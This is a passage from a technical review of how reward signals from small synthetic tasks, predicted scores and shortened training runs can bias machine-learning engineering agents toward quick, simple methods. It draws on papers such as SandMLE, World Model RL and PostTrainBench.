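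This reward has a weakness of its own, because a tiny improvement receives the same reward as a breakthrough. Best of three is also a much easier test than best of 128. The agent's suggestions arguably became less ambitious too. The share about model architecture fell from 28.5% to 25.3%, while the share about feature engineering (choosing and transforming the input data) rose from 13.4% to 20.9%. But Zhang and colleagues found that suggestions about features improved solutions more often than suggestions about how to train the model, so the less ambitious ideas may have been better in this case.

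## Rewards from small tasks and predicted scores

Some researchers avoid long waits by training agents on tasks so small that most programs finish in seconds. Others use a language model to predict a program's score, so most programs never run. Either approach could still teach an agent to prefer simple methods, because a simple method may be the best one on a small task, and a predictor may underrate methods that take a long time to run.

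### Training on 50 to 200 examples

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SandMLE, a system from Meta that turns real Kaggle competitions into small artificial ones. The system was used to make 848 training tasks, with 50 to 200 examples each, from 60 MLE-bench tasks that average about four million examples each. Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 196 seconds on the original tasks and 14 seconds on the small ones.

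Language models do the conversion by reducing a real task to its structure, moving it to a new subject and inventing a hidden rule that determines the correct answers. They also write the code that generates the data and grades submissions. For example, a competition to identify animals in photographs became a task to classify road damage in 147 artificial images. The correct label depends on measurable properties such as contrast and the proportion of edge pixels. Motion blur makes these properties harder to measure.

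The agent has up to 20 turns to write, run and revise a program. Zhou and colleagues train it with GRPO and add up rewards for the milestones it passes:

| Milestone | Reward | Total so far | Example of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | up to 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Valid submission | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.5 | Always predicting the most common class |
| Bronze | 0.2 | 0.7 | Linear regression |
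| Silver | 0.2 | 0.9 | Random forest |
| Gold | 0.1 | 1.0 | A score of 0.90 when 10% of the data is noise |

*The thresholds are examples from the prompt used to design the tasks. Actual thresholds vary.*

With these thresholds, a program slightly better than a random forest earns 0.9, and a perfect one earns only 0.1 more. So the agent has a clear incentive to improve on linear regression but little to go beyond a random forest.

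Running time doesn't affect the reward unless a step takes more than 90 seconds, in which case Zhou and colleagues leave the whole attempt out of the update. This avoids a heavy timeout penalty, which could teach an agent to avoid slow programs. If a slow program scores higher whenever it finishes, occasional timeouts weaken its reinforcement but don't reverse it. But the agent can never learn the value of a program that always takes more than 90 seconds.

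### Whether small datasets teach simplicity

A flexible model trained on about a hundred examples can easily fit the noise in them, so a simpler model often predicts better. An agent trained on tasks this small might learn to choose linear models and small random forests, and keep doing so when it has millions of examples and a neural network would do better.

The test sets are even smaller. The data-generation prompt specifies a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, so a task with 150 examples would have about 25 for testing. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on 25 examples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An ambitious method that improves accuracy by three points would often show no visible gain on such a test.

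But small datasets also make ambitious methods quick to try. A neural network that needs hours on the full data may train in seconds on 125 examples, so the agent can practice getting it to work. The hidden rules can also reward ingenuity. Zhou and colleagues expect that a gold score on the road damage task requires removing the blur, analyzing frequencies in the image or combining several frames. These techniques are more elaborate than using a stock model but not necessarily slow.

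The trained agents improved on full-size tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite to compare the agents with the original models and with models fine-tuned on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | SandMLE | Fine-tuned, then SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

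*Number of competitions with a medal, calculated from the published percentages.*

Models trained with SandMLE had medal rates 20.3% to 66.9% higher than those of the fine-tuned models, but this was only one or two more medals per model. Avoiding crashes does not fully explain the gains, since the 8B model trained with SandMLE won more medals than the fine-tuned one despite producing fewer valid submissions (14 compared with 16).

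On MLE-Dojo, reliability seems to account for more of the gain. The HumanRank score, which measures how high a submission places among human contestants, rose by up to 32.4%, but the share of valid submissions also rose.

| Model and agent software | HumanRank, original → SandMLE | Valid submissions | HumanRank per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 9.6 → 12.6 | 27% → 40% | 35 → 31 |
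| 14B, AIDE | 37.7 → 37.9 | 74% → 76% | 51 → 50 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 29.1 → 38.6 | 71% → 84% | 41 → 46 |
| 30B, AIDE | 26.0 → 28.7 | 60% → 77% | 44 → 37 |

*The last column is an original calculation that assumes invalid submissions score zero.*

The average valid submission placed higher in only one of the four settings. This doesn't prove that the agents chose worse methods in the other three, because the additional valid submissions may have come from harder competitions.

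In the MLE-bench tests, each program could run for four hours instead of 90 seconds, so an agent that had learned to favor quick methods might have left most of that time unused. Zhou and colleagues do not report how long the programs ran or what types of model they trained. Their results show that practice on tiny tasks can improve performance on large ones, but the agents may still have missed better solutions that take longer to run.

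When Zhou and colleagues removed every reward except those for formatting and gold medals, the 30B model's medals fell from six to three, and the smaller models also won fewer. An agent that almost never wins gold gets nearly the same reward every time, so it has little to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether stronger language models did better on their small tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its comparisons, while GPT-4o mini won 25.5%. The tasks therefore reward skill, but this doesn't show that the methods that work best on small datasets also work best on full ones. A more direct test would train the same set of programs on a hundred examples and on the full dataset, then compare the rankings.

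### Single steps and stored results

AceGRPO and ML-Agent also shorten the wait for rewards by training on single steps. However, Zhou and colleagues object that AceGRPO's asynchronous version learns from programs written by older versions of the agent.

Once a slow program has finished, the system can store its score and reuse it without running the program again. But a program that never finishes has no score to store, so a collection of past results may contain too few slow methods from the start.

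### Replacing most runs with predictions

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the pizza experiment, train agents mostly on predicted scores. In their method, World Model RL, a language model is given the task and the agent's program and predicts what would happen if the program ran. The predictor is the model the agent started from, either Qwen3.5-4B or Qwen3.5-9B, and it doesn't change during training.

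The predictor makes eight separate checks. Seven test for problems such as missing packages, wrong column names or a running time over the 20-minute limit, and one rates the quality of the solution. Failed checks cap the predicted score.

The system also actually runs about 10% of the groups of programs. It uses the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into realistic ones, and gives them more weight in the update, especially when they disagree with the predictions.

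| Rewards used in training | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: score | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Both, without corrections | not reported | 13.5 | not reported | 16.8 |
| Both, with corrections | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

*Average leaderboard percentile on 14 MLE-Dojo competitions not used in training.*

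Predictions alone produced about 70% of the improvement that real runs did, using about 30% of the computing time. With both corrections, the agents did better than those trained entirely on real runs. Each test competition also had a larger dataset than any training competition in its category, which is further evidence that skills learned on smaller tasks can carry over.

The predictions were not very accurate. In one run, their squared error was about as large as the spread of real scores among programs for the same task. Some of this error may be the same for every program for a task, and GRPO would cancel that part by subtracting the group's average. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues do not report whether the error was larger for slow programs.

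### What the corrections can and cannot fix

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues write a predicted score as

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

where *r* is the real score, *b* is a systematic error and ξ is random noise. Their curve can correct predictions that are generally too high or too low, but it can never change the order of two programs, because it only rises or stays flat.

Suppose a quick program scores 0.64 and a slow one 0.67, but the predictor gives them 0.64 and 0.62. If these were the only results, the best-fitting curve would give both programs 0.655. This would remove the quick program's false lead but would not show that the slow one is better. In practice, the system fits the curve to many programs, so the curve will probably rise between 0.62 and 0.64 and leave the quick program ahead.

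The proof that training converges to the best policy assumes that the systematic error depends only on the real score. A bias against slow programs breaks this assumption, because a fast program and a slow one with the same real score would get different predictions.

The real runs can still counteract such a bias if it is small. Each update uses eight groups, at least one of which runs for real. Suppose the two programs above appear in every group, and the one real group has twice the weight of each predicted group. The real group favors the slow program by 0.03. If the seven predicted groups favor the quick one by *x*, the two sides balance when

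$$2 \times 0.03 = 7x$$

so *x* is about 0.009. If the corrected predictions give the quick program a larger false lead than this, training moves toward it. At the maximum weight of four for real results, the limit is about 0.017.

The predictor could also overrate slow programs. It is prompted to report a failure only when it is certain, so it may pass programs that would time out in a real run.

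### Which programs predictors misjudge

Timeouts seem especially hard to predict. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 past programs to predict their output, including errors and scores. It correctly recognized 95.6% of programs that ran without an error, but only 61.7% of those that timed out or were interrupted. Ko and colleagues explain that the predictor has to estimate running time from the size of the model each program trains, the amount of data and the number of epochs.

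The system uses the predictions to choose which programs an agent should run, not as training rewards. One version skips every program it predicts will time out, so a mistaken prediction about a slow but excellent program would go undetected. Another version gives a bonus to programs whose outcome is uncertain. In a separate comparison, this bonus raised the average leaderboard percentile from 38.6 to 45.4. The bonus may help programs whose predicted scores are too low, but only if those predictions are also uncertain.

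*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,438 pairs of working programs from 26 tasks. The more complex program performed better only 50.8% of the time, so a predictor that always favored the simpler one would do no better than chance. GPT-5.1 picked the better program 62.0% of the time for traditional methods and 57.7% for modern ones. Its judgments of modern methods are less reliable, but these figures do not show whether it rates them too low or too high.

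A predictor can also become unreliable when the agent's programs differ from those the predictor was trained on. The Stanford student who repeated the pizza experiment trained a reward model to pick the better of two Kaggle solutions. The model was right for 62.9% of new Kaggle pairs but only 52.1% of pairs written by the agent, which is close to chance. After further training on 512 pairs of the agent's own programs, its accuracy on other pairs of the agent's programs rose to 69.3%.

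The student planned to use these predictions as rewards, but memory problems prevented a complete training run. Recalibration might not have helped with slow methods anyway, because the agent had settled on logistic regression and its programs probably included few other methods. A reward model trained on such programs can learn to rank small variations on one method and still predict a neural network's score poorly.

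### How much accuracy a predictor needs

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) tested predictors inside three existing agents, using the predictions to guide the search for a good program but not to train the agent. The paper's own predictor picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, and in 71.5% of pairs where neither program had appeared in its training data. It made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, and their average scores stayed about the same or improved. A predictor that was right 56.0% of the time lowered the scores of all three agents. Each result comes from one run on each of ten tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain.

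The choice of what to predict also affects how much risk an agent should take. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with 51% probability and zero otherwise. The risky program is more likely to win, but its average score is only about 0.31. An agent rewarded with the predicted chance of winning would prefer the risky program, while one rewarded with the predicted average score would prefer the safe one.

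Lee and colleagues also prove that reasoning about a program cannot add evidence beyond what the code and task description contain. A small experiment can provide new evidence. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which of an agent's ideas to run. This raised the agent's average score on a set of research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and the score rose to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Pilots can introduce their own bias if methods that learn quickly look better in them.

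### Testing for a bias against slow methods

A predictor can have high overall accuracy and still be biased toward quick programs. Suppose the slow program is better in half of all pairs. A predictor that is right 95% of the time when the quick program is better, but only 64% of the time when the slow one is, would have an overall accuracy of 79.5%.

To detect this, researchers could run quick and slow programs for the same tasks with a generous time limit, then compare the prediction errors for programs with the same real score:

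$$D(r) = \mathbb{E}[\hat r - r \mid \text{slow},\, r] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r - r \mid \text{quick},\, r]$$

If *D* is consistently negative, the predictor underrates slow programs. Matching programs by real score matters because a conservative predictor may underrate all excellent programs, quick or slow. Researchers should also count how often the predictor predicts a timeout for a slow program that finishes. Ko and colleagues' test set would suit this comparison because they balanced it between programs that took up to five seconds and slower ones.

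A biased predictor might not change what an agent learns if real runs correct it often enough. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues have already trained otherwise similar agents on real and predicted rewards, so they could compare how long the agents' valid programs run and the best scores the agents reach under a long time limit. If the agents trained on predictions wrote faster programs and had lower best scores, that would be good evidence that training on predictions had taught them to avoid slow but useful methods.

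## Studies of shortened training runs and early measurements

Developers can also get rewards sooner by keeping the full dataset and training each model for less time. For example, the reward might be based on the loss after one hour of training for a model that would normally train for sixteen. Like a small dataset, a short run can change which method looks best, because some methods that start slowly end up better than those that learn quickly and level off.

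### When the early leader loses

Suppose an agent can write two programs, A and B, whose losses after *t* hours of training are

$$L_A = 3.10 + \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad L_B = 2.90 + \frac{0.90}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The first number in each formula is the loss the program approaches with unlimited training. The second determines how far the loss is above that level at any given time.

| Hours of training | Loss of A | Loss of B |
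|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.10 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 16 | 3.225 | 3.125 |

The curves cross when *t* = ((0.90 − 0.50)/(3.10 − 2.90))², which is 4 hours.

Suppose the reward is the negative of the loss at 1 hour and the agent writes each program half the time. The expected reward is −3.70, so the advantage is +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B. Every update makes A more likely, until the agent almost never writes B. If the reward used the loss at 16 hours instead, the advantages would be −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, and the agent would learn to favor B.

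The corrections for other biases don't help here. Both runs last an hour, so duration weighting treats them equally. Neither program fails, so the penalty for failure is irrelevant. Rewarding the best of several samples also favors A, because A has the lower loss at 1 hour. More accurate measurements would only make the agent more certain to choose A.

Choosing A is a serious mistake if the model is meant to train for longer. A needs 400 hours to reach the loss that B reaches in 16, and its loss can never fall below 3.10, a level B passes after about 20 hours. But if the real training run will last only an hour, A is the right choice and the agent's learned preference for it is correct.

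### Learning rates tuned over short horizons

One well-understood cause of such reversals is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. It usually starts high and decays toward zero by the end of training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that tuning the learning rate for early results makes it decay far too soon.

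The explanation depends on two features of most neural network training. The loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and each update is partly random because it uses only a small batch of data. With a high learning rate, the parameters make good progress in the shallow directions but keep bouncing in the steep ones, which raises the loss. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing at once, so the loss drops, but progress in the shallow directions nearly stops too.

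A loss with just one steep and one shallow direction is enough to produce the effect.

| | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after 20 steps | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| – from bouncing in the steep direction | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| – from distance left in the shallow direction | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Loss after 200 steps | 0.24 | 0.42 |

*Original calculation using the noise model of Wu and colleagues, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The parameters start at the minimum in the steep direction and 10 units away in the shallow one. Losses are measured from the minimum.*

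After 20 steps the low rate looks better, although the high rate has made more lasting progress. Decaying the high rate at that point would remove most of the 0.17 and make its result better than the low rate's.

In a noisy simulation with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, Wu and colleagues compared a schedule tuned for the final loss with one that always minimized the loss at the next step. The first schedule reached a final loss of 4.25 and the second 63.86. Without the noise, the two schedules performed equally well.

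They also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with a schedule tuned over the first 100 steps as with one tuned over all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller. They named the effect short-horizon bias.

Automatic tuning methods from the 2010s faced a similar problem. Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest and repeats until one remains. If it compares A and B at 1 hour, it drops B without measuring how B performs after longer training. Hyperband guards against this by repeating the procedure with different starting lengths, including some in which a few candidates get long runs from the beginning. Candidates that improve slowly then have a better chance of being kept, but fewer candidates can be tested.

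### Optimizer rankings that change during training

More recent evidence comes from research on optimizers, the rules that turn each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured training data in multiples of the "Chinchilla optimum", about 20 tokens per parameter.

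Measurements taken mid-run were often misleading. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate decayed. Changing only the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too high. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

Rankings also differ between short and long runs that have both finished, so waiting for runs to end doesn't solve the whole problem. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times, a reversal similar to the crossing of A and B. They had tuned the settings separately for each amount of data, so a badly chosen schedule is an unlikely explanation.

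The advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew. AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives to reach the same loss at 130 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Despite that prediction, the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the nanoGPT speedrun, where Muon originated, and uses Muon as its example of a small-scale discovery that reached large models. It expects that tricks that only help at small scale probably won't transfer. Adoption doesn't show how much Muon helps in large models, though, and the prediction of Wen and colleagues extends well beyond the largest model they trained. Muon may be worth using for reasons that a small speedup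 in a 1.2-billion-parameter model doesn't capture.

When optimizers are compared, poor tuning can affect the result more than the choice of optimizer does. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe doubled training speed on a model with about 100 million parameters, a larger gain than any new optimizer achieved over well-tuned AdamW. An agent that swaps the optimizer in a short run and leaves the other settings alone may therefore mostly measure how well the old settings suit the new optimizer.

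### What five-minute experiments favor

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, relies entirely on short runs. An agent edits one training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts new text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). It keeps the change only if the result improves. According to O'Reilly, the agent in Karpathy's own run completed 700 experiments in 48 hours and found 20 genuine improvements, which together made training 11% faster.

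This loop doesn't train the agent, so the agent can't acquire a lasting preference for methods that learn fast. But the loop selects changes by their early results, as a reward from truncated runs would, so the changes it keeps are a good guide to what such a reward would encourage.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which an agent improved the result by 2.82%. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in a five-minute run, but the number of updates is less of a constraint in a longer run, so this gain may not carry over.

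*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured how quickly this kind of advantage fades. It varied five settings in a planned set of combinations, using a training script derived from autoresearch.

| Change | Effect at 2 minutes | At 5 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the batch size | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| 8 layers instead of 6 | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
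| Wider layers | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |

*Change in bits per byte; positive numbers are worse. The 2-minute effects come from one run per combination, the others from five.*

At 2 minutes, an agent would have a strong incentive to use small batches and small networks. By 10 minutes, the penalties for larger batches and larger networks had each shrunk by at least four-fifths.

Longer runs reversed the ranking of three promising recipes. At 10 minutes they scored 1.089, 1.090 and 1.096, where lower is better. At 60 minutes they scored 0.984, 0.982 and 0.975. The third recipe, which went from worst to best, was also the largest, with 50.3 million parameters against 39.8 million for each of the other two. It stayed ahead of the second recipe in runs of 12 and 24 hours, which did not include the first recipe.

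The change in ranking between 10 and 60 minutes is less certain than these scores suggest. The 10-minute scores come from separate sets of runs, and in another set the larger network was already slightly ahead of earlier favorites at 10 minutes. On a second machine with a different GPU, it led at both 10 and 60 minutes. Chavarro Polania warns that the network's size alone might explain its 60-minute result. That would weaken the case for the search method under study, but it fits the idea that short runs undervalue larger networks.

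### Do the discoveries survive longer training?

Some discoveries from small experiments carry over to larger models. Karpathy's nanochat project records how quickly its code can train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of tests, using eight H100 GPUs. nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports that a private version of autoresearch found improvements on a 12-layer model. Applied to a 24-layer model, these changes cut the record from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and the average score over five runs was comfortably above GPT-2's.

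This is good evidence of transfer to a model twice as deep, in a run of nearly two hours. It is weaker evidence about five-minute runs, because the leaderboard doesn't give the length of the runs used in the search. An earlier entry describes a setting that did not transfer. A batch of about half a million tokens suited the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. The project now calculates the batch size from the network's depth.

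A more direct test gave less encouraging results. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted autoresearch to runs of up to ten minutes and asked agents to reduce the time, data or number of updates needed to reach a fixed quality. They then retrained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour, alongside the original script.

| Program optimized for | Search method | Ahead of the original until | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
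|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Data | GEAR | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Data | Sequential Search | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | not reported | 0.9409 |
| Updates | Sequential Search | not reported | 0.9365 |

All six programs lost their early leads and finished behind the script they were supposed to improve. Chen and colleagues attribute this to schedules designed for short runs. In the AutoScientists program optimized for training time, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the program's score was the same at 60 minutes as at 30 (0.9647).

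Chen and colleagues emphasize that the leads lasted four to five times the length of the original runs. Those leads probably overstate the programs' advantage, because at 30 minutes the programs' learning rates had already decayed, while the original script, judging by its strong finish, was still in the middle of its schedule. A fairer comparison would have used a version of the original script designed to finish at 30 minutes.

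The failure at 60 minutes may be just as superficial. Stretching the schedules to an hour might have restored some of the leads, but the experiment didn't include this. In a separate search, Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of ideas from the ten-minute experiments and let it test combinations in one-hour runs. The resulting model scored 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the original at the same size, so the short runs had produced ideas that were useful in longer training. But the agent could discard or rewrite those ideas, so the result doesn't show how many would have worked unchanged.

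### Where early rankings are reliable

Comparisons that use little compute often work well enough. *DataDecide* (2025) tested whether experiments on small models can identify the best training data for a billion-parameter model. For the same compute, eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one small size. Reliability depended on the test used for the final model. Results on MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam-style questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, which tests the completion of everyday descriptions. The study concerns small models and the choice of data, so it supports shortened training runs only indirectly.

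Large differences are also more likely to persist than small ones. In Chavarro Polania's experiments, the worst recipe at 5 minutes was still the worst at 10. A recipe chosen in advance to be poor ranked last at 60 minutes, 12 hours and 24 hours on the main machine, though it came second on the other machine. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers of Muon's general type beat the simpler type at every model size up to 520 million parameters, although the ranking among the Muon-type optimizers changed.

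Early results seem better at eliminating bad methods than at choosing among good ones. This may not matter much for a single decision, since the three promising recipes in Chavarro Polania's study ended within 0.010 of one another, while the poor one ended 0.017 behind the worst of them. Small mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning because it repeats them thousands of times, and GRPO can turn even a tiny false lead into a large policy update.

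### Finishing the decay and measuring more than once

Developers can remove some of the error by lowering the learning rate before they measure the loss. They copy the partly trained model, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate, measure the copy's loss and then continue training the original. When Wu and colleagues added 50 steps of decay to their simulated runs, higher learning rates looked best instead of lower ones. The extra steps add little to a long run, but they can be a large share of a five-minute run. They also can't help when the best method in finished short runs differs from the best in finished long runs, as with Muon and Soap.

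Measuring at two run lengths can show that two programs' loss curves are likely to cross. Program B's loss is 0.60 higher than A's at 15 minutes but only 0.20 higher at 1 hour, so the gap is closing fast. Averaging the measurements would hide this. Even averaging the losses at 1 hour and 16 hours would put A ahead, at 3.41 against 3.46, because A's lead at 1 hour is larger than its deficit at 16 hours.

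### Extrapolating the curve

The trend can also be used to predict the final result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models learning to solve math problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, *R*, to a curve of the form

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

where *C* is the computing used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score and *R*∞ is the ceiling. *C*mid is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *k* determines how steeply it improves. This separates methods that learn fast from methods that end up better. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked superior with little computing had lower predicted scores with a lot of it. Changing the loss function could raise the ceiling, while changes such as the order of the training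 problems mainly affected speed.

In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. The forecast needed half of the full run, so it saved only half of the compute. A smooth curve also can't predict whether a run will later become unstable, which happened with some of the methods they tried.

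Forecasts from much shorter runs depend heavily on the assumed shape of the loss curve. If a developer measures A and B at 15 minutes and 1 hour and knows that the loss falls with 1/√*t*, two measurements are enough to recover both formulas and choose B. If the developer assumes 1/*t* instead, the predicted losses at 16 hours are 3.44 for A and 3.52 for B, so A again looks better. Two measurements fit either shape perfectly, so the developer can't detect the mistake from them.

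Random variation adds to the risk. Even with the right shape, an independent error of 0.02 in each measurement would lead to the wrong choice about 3% of the time, and an error of 0.05 would do so 23% of the time.

### Rerunning the winners at full length

The most obvious safeguard is to retest promising ideas in longer runs. In comments quoted by Fortune (2026), Karpathy describes a future in which groups of agents tune small models and the best ideas move up to progressively larger scales. Retesting catches ideas that do well only in short runs, like the six programs that fell behind at 60 minutes, but it doesn't recover ideas that were eliminated in the first round because they were slow to show gains.

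Suppose an agent has written 16 programs, eight with A's loss curve and eight with B's, and the developer wants the best one for a 16-hour run.

| Procedure | Training hours | Finds a program like B? |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16 for 1 hour | 16 | No |
| Successive halving, starting at 1 hour | 80 | No |
| Run all for 1 hour, then the best four for 16 hours | 80 | No |
| Run all for 1 hour, then the best two and two random others for 16 hours | 80 | 84% of the time |
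| Run all for 15 minutes and again for 1 hour, then extrapolate | 20 | Yes, if the curve's shape is right and the measurements are accurate |
| Run all for 16 hours | 256 | Yes |

*Original calculation. Every run starts from scratch.*

Replacing two of the four finalists with random choices takes no extra compute and usually keeps a candidate that starts slowly. It also drops two good candidates, which would matter if the early ranking were right.

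To move an agent in training toward B, occasional long runs have to outweigh many short ones. Suppose 10% of the groups of programs run for 16 hours and the rest for 1 hour, so that the average run lasts 2.5 hours instead of 1. GRPO scales the advantages within each group, so A's lead in a short group counts as much as B's lead in a long one. Each long group would therefore need more than nine times the weight of a short one. With equal weights, more than half of the groups would have to run for 16 hours, which would raise the average above 8.5 hours.

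When total compute is fixed, longer runs also allow less exploration. To find the smallest model that met a quality requirement, Chen and colleagues split 20 GPU-hours into anywhere from 60 runs of 20 minutes to 12 runs of 100 minutes. The 60 short runs found the smallest one, while longer runs produced larger models that predicted text better. The requirement was very loose, which favored short runs.

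Si and colleagues, whose nanoGPT runs all lasted 25 minutes, acknowledge that their best ideas may not work at larger scales or on other data. They suggest testing explicitly whether ideas transfer, and perhaps making transfer part of the objective. An agent would then earn reward for ideas that still work in larger runs, but computing each reward would require at least one such run, which the short runs were meant to avoid.

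## Observations of general-purpose agents working under time limits

Agents built on general-purpose language models also often stop early and choose standard methods, although the researchers who tested them did not train them on the task scores. But some current agents work for days if the software around them keeps them running, and some run experiments to the end long after early results have settled the question.

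Outsiders can't trace these habits to a particular reward, because the companies behind most of these models disclose little about their training. That training may well have included reinforcement learning on programming tasks with time limits. Still, if agents behave similarly with other prompts, tasks and software, the setup Yang and colleagues used is not the only possible cause.

### Early results from 2024

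Chan and colleagues told agents to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours that MLE-bench allows. They ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with three kinds of agent software. Runs with the two general-purpose kinds, MLAB and OpenHands, tended to end early, sometimes within minutes. The third, AIDE, was built for Kaggle competitions and kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or the model had produced 500 solutions.

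GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE may lead partly because it keeps working longer, but it also organizes the search differently. Raising the time limit to 100 hours increased GPT-4o's medal rate with AIDE to 11.8%.

Adding GPUs made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results with AIDE, which won medals in 9.1% of competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The medals apparently didn't depend on methods that need a GPU, which suggests the solutions were fairly modest. The agents probably weren't deliberately favoring speed, because they rarely mentioned how long their code would run. Some runs also ended early because a command overloaded the machine's memory or disk.

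RE-Bench, which METR released the same year, compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) lists 12 minutes to 2 hours as the time a simple agent needed to reach its best score on RE-Bench. An agent that stops improving so soon may lack better ideas rather than be unwilling to keep working.

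### Ten hours to train a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 GPU to make a small language model as good as possible at one test, such as math problems or programming. The agents could check the remaining time at any point. The prompt gave ten hours as a maximum and included no instruction to use it all.

Most agents finished well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex stopped even sooner.

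| Model | Reasoning effort | Average time used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 minutes | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 hour 39 minutes | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 hours 45 minutes | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 hours 3 minutes | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 hours 29 minutes | 17.2 |

*The score is a weighted average over seven tests. The untrained models score 7.5.*

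Rank and colleagues found that, with the same agent software, longer runs generally scored higher, and suggested that encouraging agents to use all their time could improve results. The correlation may exist partly because stronger models both work longer and choose better methods. Changing the time limit gives more direct evidence. With a one-hour limit, agents scored about 10 to 12. Claude Opus 4.5 leveled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

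The agents in *PostTrainBench* all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, a conventional method that trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and scored 16.4, while Opus 4.6 used it in 3% and had the best score, 23.2. Choosing the standard method was therefore not obviously a mistake under a ten-hour limit. The model developers' own trained versions scored 51.1, but they used far more computing power. A later summary of the benchmark reports a score of about 28 for the agents.

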